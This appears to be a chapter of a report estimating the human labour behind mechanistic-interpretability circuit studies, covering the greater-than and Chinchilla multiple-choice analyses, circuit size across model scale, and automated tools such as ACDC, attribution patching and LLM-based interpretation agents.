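
### From the programme to the preprint

According to a footnote in the greater-than paper, Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did their work as part of REMIX, and Alexandre Variengien, who had also worked on the name study, took part during an internship. In the acknowledgements, the three credit the programme with many of the paper's ideas, techniques and collaborations, so the project almost certainly began there. They also thank Redwood for computing and travel support "thereafter", which means the work continued after the programme ended.

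Hanna and Liu did the initial experiments together. Hanna then developed and ran the final experiments and drafted the paper, while Variengien supervised the experiments and the writing. Nobody has published hours or a start date for any of this work. The preprint appeared in May 2023, about three months after a January participant in the one-month programme would have finished.

If none of the three started before December 2022, they had five months before the preprint came out. The *bounded* figure is therefore at most 15 person-months, or 2,400 hours, which they would have reached only if all three had worked on nothing else. Hanna and Liu together could have spent at most 2 person-months during the month in REMIX, including the week of training.

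A more realistic figure has to be estimated. The table assumes that Hanna and Liu each spent three weeks of a one-month stay in January on the project. For the next three months, the lower estimate assumes that Hanna worked a quarter of full time and Liu not at all, and the upper estimate assumes that Hanna worked full time and Liu a quarter. For all four months, the lower estimate assumes that Variengien spent 5% of full time on the project, and the upper estimate assumes 25%.

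| Person-months up to the end of April 2023 | Lower case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Liu during REMIX | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hanna afterwards | 0.75 | 3 |
| Liu afterwards | 0 | 0.75 |
| Variengien | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | 2.45 | 6.25 |
| Hours | about 390 | 1,000 |

It would therefore be misleading to say that this circuit took a month, because about two-fifths of the labour falls outside the programme in the lower case and about three-quarters in the upper case. The final version's acknowledgements also mention anonymous reviewers, so that version may include experiments from after May that the table leaves out.

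Hanna and colleagues report that a single GPU could run all the final experiments in under 24 hours. The path-patching experiments took no more than an hour, except those on single neurons, which took several. These figures cover only the final versions, but they suggest that the researchers spent far more time choosing experiments and interpreting results than waiting for the computer.

### The projects that did not become papers

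The greater-than study is the only published circuit that can be confidently traced to REMIX, though there may be others that don't mention the programme. Redwood Research's page about REMIX describes its aims and methods but lists no projects or results. No one has published a count of how many groups started, gave up or finished without writing anything.

The size of the programme gives a rough idea of what those projects might add to the average. If P people each gave M months and K published circuits came out of it, the average labour per circuit was

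P × M / K

If REMIX had the planned 30 to 50 people for one month each, it used 30 to 50 person-months, including 7.5 to 12.5 for the training week. If greater-than was the only circuit published, the average was 30 to 50 person-months per published circuit, at least 15 times the two person-months that Hanna and Liu could have spent at REMIX. With five published circuits, the average would be 6 to 10. These estimates assume planned attendance and exclude Redwood's staff, the longer stays of team leaders and all work after the programme.

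Counting all of this time toward the published circuits would be unfair, because Redwood also wanted to train people, find future employees and practise running a large joint project, and an unpublished analysis can still teach something. But the greater-than paper alone doesn't show how often a first attempt fails.

Most of the work on one abandoned project at Redwood, apparently separate from REMIX, was never published. Ryan Greenblatt studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that this involved reading an enormous number of examples from the web and writing a lot of code for the calculations. Greenblatt found many small heuristics, some of which corrected for others, and no short way to describe them. Unlike the greater-than task, which suited the method, choosing between "is" and "was" matters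 a great deal to the model's overall predictions, and Shlegeris suspected that such untidy behaviour was more typical of language models.

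## Multiple-choice answering in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model

Up to early 2023, researchers had explained circuits by hand only in models no larger than GPT-2 small. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, nearly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The seven researchers all worked at Google DeepMind, which had built Chinchilla. They found the components that deliver the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but could only partly explain what those components compute.

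### The task

MMLU is a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. To answer one, a model has to identify which of four answers is right and then output the letter beside it. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step. They took questions from six subjects on which Chinchilla does well and ended each prompt with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be A, B, C or D. Without the opening bracket, the model would split its probability among several nearly identical tokens.

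Smaller models of the Chinchilla family can't do this step. The researchers scored each model in two ways, by the letter it chose and by the answer text it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter. It also failed on questions that required no knowledge, only matching a given token to one of four options. Both smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so they had at least learned the format.

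So this family had no small model in which to work out the circuit first. That made the task a fair test of manual analysis at scale, though the task may not require a large model. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models had seen too few multiple-choice questions in training. A later forum post, *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, supports this, since a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored above 90% on a similar word-matching test. Someone starting today could study the behaviour in a much smaller model.

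### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of its 80 layers) and 80 MLP layers, while GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers combined. The number of connections between these components grows even faster. Chinchilla has about 40 million, counted by the method that gave Conmy and colleagues about 32,000 for GPT-2 small.

Patching every component would have taken a separate run for each. The researchers avoided this with direct logit attribution, which uses the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of all the components' outputs. The model divides that sum by its overall size (the root mean square, or RMS) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get the logits. If the RMS is held fixed, each component's direct contribution is

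d = W_U f / RMS

where f is the component's output at the last position. A single run of the model gives this value for all 5,200 components at once. A component that raises all four letters equally doesn't help to choose between them, so the researchers subtracted the average over the letters. For a question whose answer is C, the net effect is

d_C − (d_A + d_B + d_C + d_D) / 4

They averaged each component's effect over 128 questions and ranked the components. The top 45, consisting of 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect. These 45 make up less than 1% of the model's components but include 16% of its MLP layers.

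Lieberum and colleagues chose the 80% cutoff, and it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the 45 components reproduce. To measure that, they patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another question with a different correct letter. The model then mostly gave the first question's letter. They report recovering "most of the loss and accuracy" on their chosen subjects, and chart the results for each letter without giving an overall percentage.

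This test is easier to pass than the faithfulness test of the name circuit, because the stored outputs already contain whatever the earlier layers computed. It shows that the 45 components carry the answer to the output, but not how the model arrived at it. The 45 components are the end of a circuit, so their number can't be compared directly with the 26 heads in the name circuit.

When the researchers patched the components one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which include effects that pass through later components. On questions where the answer was B, almost every component seemed to make the right answer less likely. The researchers could not explain either result and decided not to use the total effects to shorten the list.

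### How the model chooses the letter

The researchers sorted the 32 heads by which tokens they attend to. Correct-letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, and uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters. Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen existing information. The boundaries between these groups are blurred. Most of the 13 MLP layers favour one or two particular letters.

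A correct-letter head can't learn from the letter C alone that C is right, because each letter comes before its answer text and a transformer can't pass information backwards. The researchers used path patching to find where the information comes from, and proposed the following circuit:

1. MLP layers in the early and middle part of the model add information about each letter at that letter's position.
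2. Content-gatherer heads, of which 24.18 is the most important, attend from the end of the prompt to the last tokens of the right answer's text. They bring information about that answer to the final position.
3. Correct-letter heads use this information in their queries, attend to the matching letter, and copy it to the output.

The researchers did not validate every connection. They also don't know how the content gatherers recognise the right text, or how the model condenses an answer into its last tokens.

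Most of their interpretive work went into the third step. They collected each correct-letter head's queries and keys on 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages, and looked for the directions in which the vectors varied most. Three dimensions captured about 65 to 80% of the variance. Restricting the heads to those three did no measurable harm, so the heads need almost nothing else from their queries and keys for this task. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four clusters, one for each letter, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions would be enough for any four points, so that number is unsurprising.

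### Changing the answer labels

The clusters could stand for positions in a list (first, second, third, fourth) or for the letters A to D. To find out which, the researchers changed the prompts and tested whether the same three dimensions still controlled the heads.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons in place of line breaks | No significant difference |
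| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | A third to half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | No apparent contribution from the heads |

The result for random letters suggests that the heads use a mixture of list position and letter identity. The result for numbers is harder to interpret because Chinchilla did badly with them. The researchers had to reword the number prompts because the tokenizer would have merged each number with its brackets. They also had to add up the probabilities of several ways of writing the answer.

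They also tried to write the heads' function as a short computer program, in which a head looks up the number of the right item and copies its label. They conceded that the program is only a first approximation, because it would treat the labels A, B, C, D and O, E, B, P alike and the heads do not. They found largely the same components at work on the token-matching questions, which used the ordinary labels, so the explanation holds beyond MMLU. It fails when the labels change, where a real understanding of the heads should have been most useful.

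Later work has added detail, but the explanation is still incomplete. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traced the choice of letter to attention in a few middle layers. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) describes two stages, in which the model first selects an answer's content and then links it to a symbol. This fits the circuit proposed for Chinchilla.

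In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question. Using learned features, as Goodfire did for the greater-than task, they found "correct answer" features that draw attention to the right option. They tested these by strengthening or weakening them at different options. They could not work out how the model computes these features, because the relevant inputs lay in the part of the model's activity that the learned features failed to capture.

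The forum post disputes that such features are the main mechanism. Its author put the question after the options, so that the model could not identify the right option while reading them. Llama models, including one with 70 billion parameters, used nearly the same final heads in either order. The author acknowledges that different mechanisms could feed the same final heads, so the experiment doesn't rule out the features. In Chinchilla, too, the researchers understand the last steps much better than the earlier ones.

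### Which costs grew with the model

Computation grew the most. One run of Chinchilla takes nearly 600 times as much arithmetic as a run of GPT-2 small on the same text. Patching every component separately would also take 33 times as many runs, for a total of about 20,000 times the computation. Direct logit attribution avoided the extra runs in the first search, but each run still took nearly 600 times as much arithmetic.

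The model was also hard to work with. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 140 gigabytes. That was too much for any single processor of the time, so software for reading and changing the model's internal values had to work across many machines. Matthew Rahtz and Vladimir Mikulik had designed a codebase for small models, and János Kramár "extensively redesigned" it for large ones with help from Tom Lieberum. Two other DeepMind employees helped the team connect to the company's language models and accommodated the changes the team needed. Outsiders could not have done the study, because DeepMind never released Chinchilla.

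The procedure hardly changed. In a post introducing *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Neel Nanda, one of the seven researchers, wrote that the standard techniques "basically continued to work", though the infrastructure was a "massive" pain. After the first search the researchers had 32 heads to classify, only a few more than in the name circuit, although Chinchilla has 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small. The number stayed low partly because they mostly studied only the end of the circuit.

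It is unclear whether Chinchilla's size helps explain why the interpretation was incomplete. Nanda guessed that circuits are "pretty messy at all scales", and the gaps in the explanations of the two-layer and four-layer models support this guess. Nanda became slightly more optimistic about studying small models, where experiments give results much faster.

### Seven authors and "many months"

Lieberum led the project and did most of the experiments. Rahtz helped with the analysis and project management in the later stages, and the two drafted the paper together. Mikulik proposed the project, and Nanda, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving gave advice. A programme manager, Orlagh Burns, supported the team. The title page therefore lists many more people than did the daily work, and it omits some who helped.

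The only public statement of how long the analysis took comes from Nanda, who called finding the circuit a "many month manual slog". This counts as a *stated* duration because he was a member of the team, although he was neither a main contributor nor the main adviser. He gave no number and didn't say whether he meant calendar months or months of full-time work, or whether he was including time spent rebuilding the software. Lieberum and colleagues posted the preprint on 18 July 2023, but there is no published start date, so no *bounded* figure is possible. In the paper, they call manual identification and classification "very labor intensive" and recommend automating as much of it as possible.

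### Known circuits in models of different sizes

One circuit in one large model can't show how circuits change as models grow. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four behaviours through the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the same data at different sizes. The behaviours were choosing the right name, completing a range of years, matching a pronoun to a name ("Paul" with "he") and matching a verb to its subject ("keys" with "are").

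The researchers tested the behaviours in seven models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They looked for circuits only in the five models with up to 2.8 billion, because the two largest would have taken too much computation. EleutherAI had saved each model at 154 points in its training, so the study covers about 3,000 combinations of model, task and training stage. Software estimated the importance of every connection, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

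The researchers examined the name task most closely. They analysed the 160-million-parameter model by path patching, much as Wang and colleagues had analysed GPT-2 small, and found a similar algorithm. They then measured the share of each step that the known types of head accounted for in four models, at many stages of training. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. Individual heads started and stopped contributing during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task using other heads.

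The algorithm varied between models. The smallest of the four did not use duplicate-token heads, but the others did. Heads that lower the scores of names already mentioned help the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small suppress the right one.

Larger models had circuits with more components. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.72 for names and for verbs, 0.9 for years and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues explain that larger models use more heads of the same kind, not more specialised ones. Each correlation seems to rest on only five models, so only the 0.9 would be statistically significant by the usual test. A correlation also doesn't show how fast circuits grow with model size.

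Other counting methods give different answers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads one must remove to cut a model's performance by 80%. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted heads that attend in the pattern typical of induction and checked that removing them harms the model.

| Study and task | Models | What was counted | Result, smallest to largest model |
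|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues, four tasks | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion | Components that keep 80% of performance | Increases |
| Venkatesh, names | Pythia, 160 million to 6.9 billion | Heads removed to destroy 80% | 5, 2, 3 |
| Venkatesh, names | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion | Heads removed to destroy 80% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Venkatesh, induction | Pythia, 1.4 and 6.9 billion | Heads removed to destroy 80% | 22, 28 |
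| Venkatesh, induction | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion | Heads removed to destroy 80% | 2, 6, 6 |
| Xu, induction | Several families, 51 million to 7 billion | Heads with the induction pattern | 3 to 6 throughout |

The results for names in the Pythia models don't contradict each other, because a task may need many heads to work and still break when a few are missing. The number of heads counted also depends on the cutoff. Xu counts three induction heads in one Pythia model with a strict threshold and six with a looser one. Venkatesh attributes the small numbers in Qwen2.5 to its design, in which several heads share keys and values, but acknowledges that the two model families also differ in their training data and tokenizers.

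A circuit with few components isn't necessarily easy to explain. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when they used one search method, and by 5.4 points more when they used a second. Many of the components seem to matter for almost everything the model does. That may also explain why, in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, a head in the first layer mattered most both for choosing names and for recalling facts. Researchers can find such a head quickly, but it doesn't explain much about either task.

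### Repeating an analysis and starting a new one

Tigges and colleagues could reuse the prompts, metrics and tests for each type of head from earlier studies. A program scored the heads, so a larger circuit mostly meant more computation. People still had to confirm some of the labels by looking at attention patterns, and to notice where a model departed from the known algorithm. The experiments ran over two months on eight GPUs, and the researchers estimate that they needed about a quarter of that capacity. They don't report their own hours, but they could not have covered about 3,000 combinations in two months if each had needed an analysis like the one of GPT-2 small.

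The work of repeating a known analysis on a larger model therefore probably grows much more slowly than the model does, at least within one family. It is uncertain whether this holds across families, since Conmy reported that GPT-Neo predicts names mainly through its MLP layers.

The study offers little guidance on new behaviours. The researchers chose tasks that small models can do, and nearly all the Pythia models ended up doing them about equally well. The researchers warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Multiple-choice answering was a task that the small Chinchilla models couldn't do. Lieberum and colleagues had no earlier circuit to look for, so they had to define the types of head themselves and invent the tests with changed labels. After many months, they had explained only the last part of the circuit.

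## Repeating the analyses with software and AI agents

Lieberum and colleagues finished the Chinchilla study by recommending that researchers automate as much of the manual work as possible. Others had already begun. Software can now do most of the search for a circuit's parts, and AI agents can propose labels for them, but progress has been uneven:

| Step | What software can do | What people still provide |
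|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour, write prompts and pick a metric | Screen many prompts for surprising behaviour | Nearly everything |
| Find the connections that matter | Run the whole search | Altered prompts, the units of the graph and a cutoff |
| Work out what each part does | Propose labels and run experiments on them | The circuit, the experimental tools and a check of the labels |
| Test the explanation | Calculate scores | The explanation, and a decision on which score counts |

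### How ACDC searches for a circuit

Conmy and colleagues automated the second step with ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) note in *Automatic Circuit Discovery* that much of this work took place during REMIX, so some of that programme's labour went into building a tool rather than analysing a circuit.

The researcher supplies normal prompts, altered prompts and a threshold τ. ACDC measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The search then runs as follows:

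1. Start with every connection in the model intact, and go through the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, cut one incoming connection, so that it carries its value from the altered prompt.
3. Run the model and measure how far its predictions now are from those of the full model.
4. If the cut raised the divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
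5. Go on to the next connection, until none is left to test.

If G is the full model, H the graph at this point in the search and H′ the same graph with one more connection cut, the cut is permanent when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

Take an imaginary model with two heads, A in the first layer and B in the second, and three connections. With τ = 0.05 and invented divergences, the search might go like this:

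| Connection tested | Divergence before | Divergence after | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to output | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Restore |
| A to output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Cut |
| A to B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Restore |

The circuit runs from A through B to the output. A threshold of 0.01 would have kept all three connections, and a threshold of 0.3 would have kept only the one from B to the output.

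Because the rule compares each cut with the current graph rather than the full model, small losses can add up. At τ = 0.05, a thousand cuts that each raise the divergence by 0.001 would all pass, raising it by 1 in total. The order of testing can also affect the results, as Conmy and colleagues found for induction.

### Tests on the hand-built circuits

For the greater-than task, the ACDC search kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the circuit. At the same level of detail, the hand-found circuit has 262 connections, so the search recovered about a quarter of them. Many of the others may not matter, because Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the circuit by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next.

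This result depended on the settings. The researchers ran ACDC at many thresholds and scored how well it separated the hand-found connections from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets about 0.5. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC scored 0.85 on the greater-than task and 0.87 on the names task. With each task's own metric, the scores fell to 0.46 and 0.59. The run that found the 68 connections used the task's own metric, at a threshold of 0.01585. A researcher without a hand-found circuit would not have known to choose that threshold.

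On the name task, one run took 8 minutes on a single A100 GPU and found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. These nine heads were enough to do the task. The run used 50 sentences from one template and did not separate each head's queries, keys and values, which made it faster. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours. Conmy and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the nine heads included previous-token heads.

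The nine did not include the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. When a program is set to maximize logit difference, removing such a head always counts as an improvement, so ACDC missed them at every threshold with that metric. With KL divergence, any change in the predictions counts as damage, so ACDC can find these heads, but only at very low thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, it found both negative name movers in a circuit of 443 connections, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

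ACDC can also omit heads because they are redundant. In a tiny artificial model where either of two heads was enough, it discarded the first one it tested and kept the second. An automated search will therefore probably miss some of the backup heads in the name circuit.

The docstring results are more favourable to the software. Heimersheim and Janiak had described which connections they thought mattered but could test only their list of heads, because they had no software for editing single connections. Conmy and colleagues, who included Heimersheim, later ran the missing test:

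| Version of the docstring circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight hand-found heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Only the connections described by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

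With only the connections described by hand, the model on average gives a wrong name a higher score than the correct one. ACDC found a circuit of 98 connections that does much better than the eight heads with all 464 of their connections. It also showed where head 1.0, which the original researchers had added without understanding it, fits into the circuit. But the search did not separate positions in the text, so it could not reveal that head 1.4 does two different jobs. Separating positions would have made the experiments much slower.

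All these tests began with prompts that people had already refined, such as the three-name sentences from the name study. The eight-minute run therefore replaced the manual patching, but not the work of finding suitable prompts.

An unexplained behaviour is a better test of how much labour the tool saves. In one early case described by Conmy and colleagues, Chris Mathwin and others used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The search showed that information about the name passes through the word "is", which the researchers had not expected. They still had to write the prompts, decide which positions to separate, look at the attention patterns and confirm the route with path patching. There is no record of how many hours this took.

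Atkinson and Prakash considered ACDC's results "relatively poor" and thought its main contribution was the idea that software can search for circuits and be tested against those found by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits are an unreliable standard, since the people who found them often reported gaps in their understanding. A program could therefore be right even when its circuit differs from the hand-found one.

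### Faster searches with gradients

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. That is about 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small and would be about 40 million for Chinchilla. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For a connection whose value is e on the normal prompt and e′ on the altered one, the estimated effect on the metric L is

(e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the connection's value changes. If the value would go from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.1, the estimated effect is −0.3. Two forward runs and one backward run give the gradients for all connections at once. The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

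The estimate relies on the metric changing in a straight line between the two values, which it often doesn't. Atkinson and Prakash report that the estimated effects of single connections do not correlate with the measured ones, although the circuits found this way matched the hand-found ones better than ACDC's did. A refinement called integrated gradients calculates the gradient at several points between the altered prompt and the normal one, and averages the results.

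Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared such methods on a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured at each size how far the circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. A score of 0 means no difference. The table gives part of their results for the name task, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and harder school science questions:

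| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | Science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

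Integrated gradients, applied between the two inputs, did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching took too long on the larger models. It also did badly on Qwen, perhaps because the researchers had to use fewer examples. The researchers did not test ACDC. This ranking is from April 2025, and the benchmark's public leaderboard accepts new methods.

The low scores show that a small share of the connections can reproduce the model's behaviour on these tasks, but not that the method found the right ones. To test that, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method that did best overall scored 0.71, and a slower variant scored 0.81. So even when the search is fully automated, a researcher may start interpreting a list that includes some wrong connections and omits some right ones.

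### From a list of parts to an explanation

Mueller and colleagues also tested software for a narrower part of the interpretation. A person writes down an algorithm that the model might use, and a program looks for the place inside the model that holds one of the algorithm's intermediate results. To check the match, the researchers copy in the activity that another prompt produces at that place and see whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

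For multiple-choice questions about colours, the proposed algorithm first works out the right answer's position in the list and then fetches the letter. The best program was good at finding where the models represent this position. In the best layer of each of three models, 93% to 96% of the transfers gave the predicted answer. For two-digit addition, the researchers proposed that models carry the one as people do. No program did better than 66% in any layer of either model tested, and the results for one model were no better than chance. The programs may have failed, or the models may add in some other way. A person had to propose the algorithm for both tasks.

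Haklay and colleagues tried to automate that part as well. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, and gave it circuits that people had already found and labelled:

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the human analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Choosing the right name | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
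| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

For GPT-2 small's name circuit, they left out the eight backup heads, which had been among the hardest to interpret.

The agent examined one component at a time. It received 20 prompts, the position in the text to study, and some initial results. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and requested experiments to test them. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens or patch activations, using the given prompts or new ones it wrote. It stopped when it had settled on a description. On average, each component took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 calls to the experimental tools. Claude then grouped the descriptions by similar function.

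The researchers scored the descriptions by having another language model, GPT-5, match each one to the closest human description for that task. They chart the accuracy by task and call it competitive with the human analyses, though rarely a perfect match. High accuracy is easier to achieve than it sounds, because GPT-5 chose from only two to seven descriptions per task. For greater-than, which had two, a random choice would be right half the time. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and could not request experiments, did about as well as the agent.

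One of the agent's published conclusions shows what such a score can miss. The agent described head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, a name mover, as finding the person who receives something because someone else is acting. This would probably match the human description, which also mentions the recipient, but it leaves out repetition, which the model mainly relies on.

Claude may also have remembered published results. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the name circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads and their functions almost correctly. All its name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads were right, but it added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token class. During the actual analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task. For the task with boxes, it said it did not know the published circuit, but it guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published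 one from a single example.

The researchers then mixed the experimental results for the name circuit with randomly shuffled values to see whether the agent was using the results. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mix, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent was not relying on memory alone. With fewer shuffled values, though, it could have been using either its memory or the pattern still visible in the data.

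Some of the disagreements were evidence against the human labels. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is labelled a "previous-token head" in the published circuit, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In the circuit for boxes, the original researchers had labelled 40 heads as fetching the right object. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples, only 12 attended most to the right object more than half the time, and one did so in just 2% of cases. A person working through 64 heads can easily give a whole group the label that fits its clearest members. Checking each head separately is tedious, so it suits an agent.

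The researchers compared groupings without relying on anyone's labels by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Heads with the same function should be interchangeable. By this measure, the human groups were more coherent than the agent's were on average in all five tasks, though only slightly in two. The agent's results also varied from run to run, and its best grouping was sometimes more coherent than the human one.

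The agent did only part of the original researchers' work. People had already chosen the behaviour, written the prompts and found the circuit, and the agent did not test whether its descriptions together explained the model's behaviour. Haklay and colleagues do not report running time or cost, so the 14.2 calls cannot be converted into hours saved. Models newer than Opus 4.1 would probably do better, but they are also more likely to have been trained on the published answers.

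### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a different way to find a circuit and needs much less preparation. It uses the learned features of a transcoder like the one Goodfire trained for the greater-than task. The graph shows which features are active on one prompt and how strongly each influences the others and the answer.

Michael Hanna, who had led the greater-than study, later helped write *circuit-tracer*, a public library for making such graphs (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The program holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, so one backward run per feature gives exact values. The user enters a single prompt, without writing altered prompts or choosing a metric. The library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and people can use it through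 a website without writing code. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who reviewed this research for a group of five organisations, counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the site.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did, a question that took up much of the work on names and docstrings. The graph also contains error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and Lindsey and colleagues report that there are sometimes too many of these to trace the important steps.

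A person then has to interpret the graph. According to *circuit-tracer*, the user removes weak connections, looks at the texts on which each feature is most active, labels the features and combines similar ones into groups called supernodes. The user can then strengthen or weaken features to test the result. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding the circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Anthropic developed the method and *stated* this figure itself, so it is better evidence than anything available for the early circuits. Anthropic added that the graphs capture only a fraction of the model's computation.

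Two later papers give more exact numbers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) puts the time at about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) puts it at one to two hours. Both cite 2025 work led by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic rather than new measurements, so they should not count as independent confirmation. According to the first paper, reading a graph takes so long because even a short factual prompt in Gemma-2 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, typically produces a graph with between 600 and 5,000 features.

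Both papers automate the grouping. The 2025 method applies fixed rules to how each feature responds across a set of related prompts. The 2026 method uses a language model to form the supernodes, which costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585. Its groups scored as well as human ones, though the scores also came from automated measures. The researchers used it to annotate graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and filter them for surprising behaviour. At one to two hours per graph, a person would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about 6 to 12.5 person-months. The software therefore makes possible a kind of search that nobody would have spent that much time doing by hand. The researchers regard the results as hypotheses that still need testing.

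### Hours per prompt and months per behaviour

Two hours for an attribution graph is hundreds of times less than the months that went into an early circuit, but the two figures are for different tasks. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", records of what happened on one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Wang and colleagues wanted an explanation that held for 100,000 sentences.

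To explain a behaviour with attribution graphs, a researcher would have to read several, work out what they have in common and test the result on new prompts. If n is the number of graphs and h the hours needed to read one, the labour is

nh + c + v

where c is the time spent combining the graphs and v the time spent on validation. With 50 graphs at two hours each, reading alone would take 100 hours. There are no published figures for c or v, and c may be large. For greater-than, someone would have to compare graphs for many start years to separate the special cases that Goodfire found from the general mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues mention merging graphs automatically as a task for future research.

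The reading time also leaves out the computing resources needed to build the transcoder. For Llama-1B, a small model, storing the activity of all layers on a billion tokens of training text takes more than 130 terabytes. Many analyses can use the same transcoder, but each new model needs its own.

Lindsey and colleagues propose comparing old and new methods by measuring the time from first noticing a new behaviour to reaching a correct, tested explanation of it. They list this as an open question and give no results.

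## Comparing the cases and extrapolating to larger models

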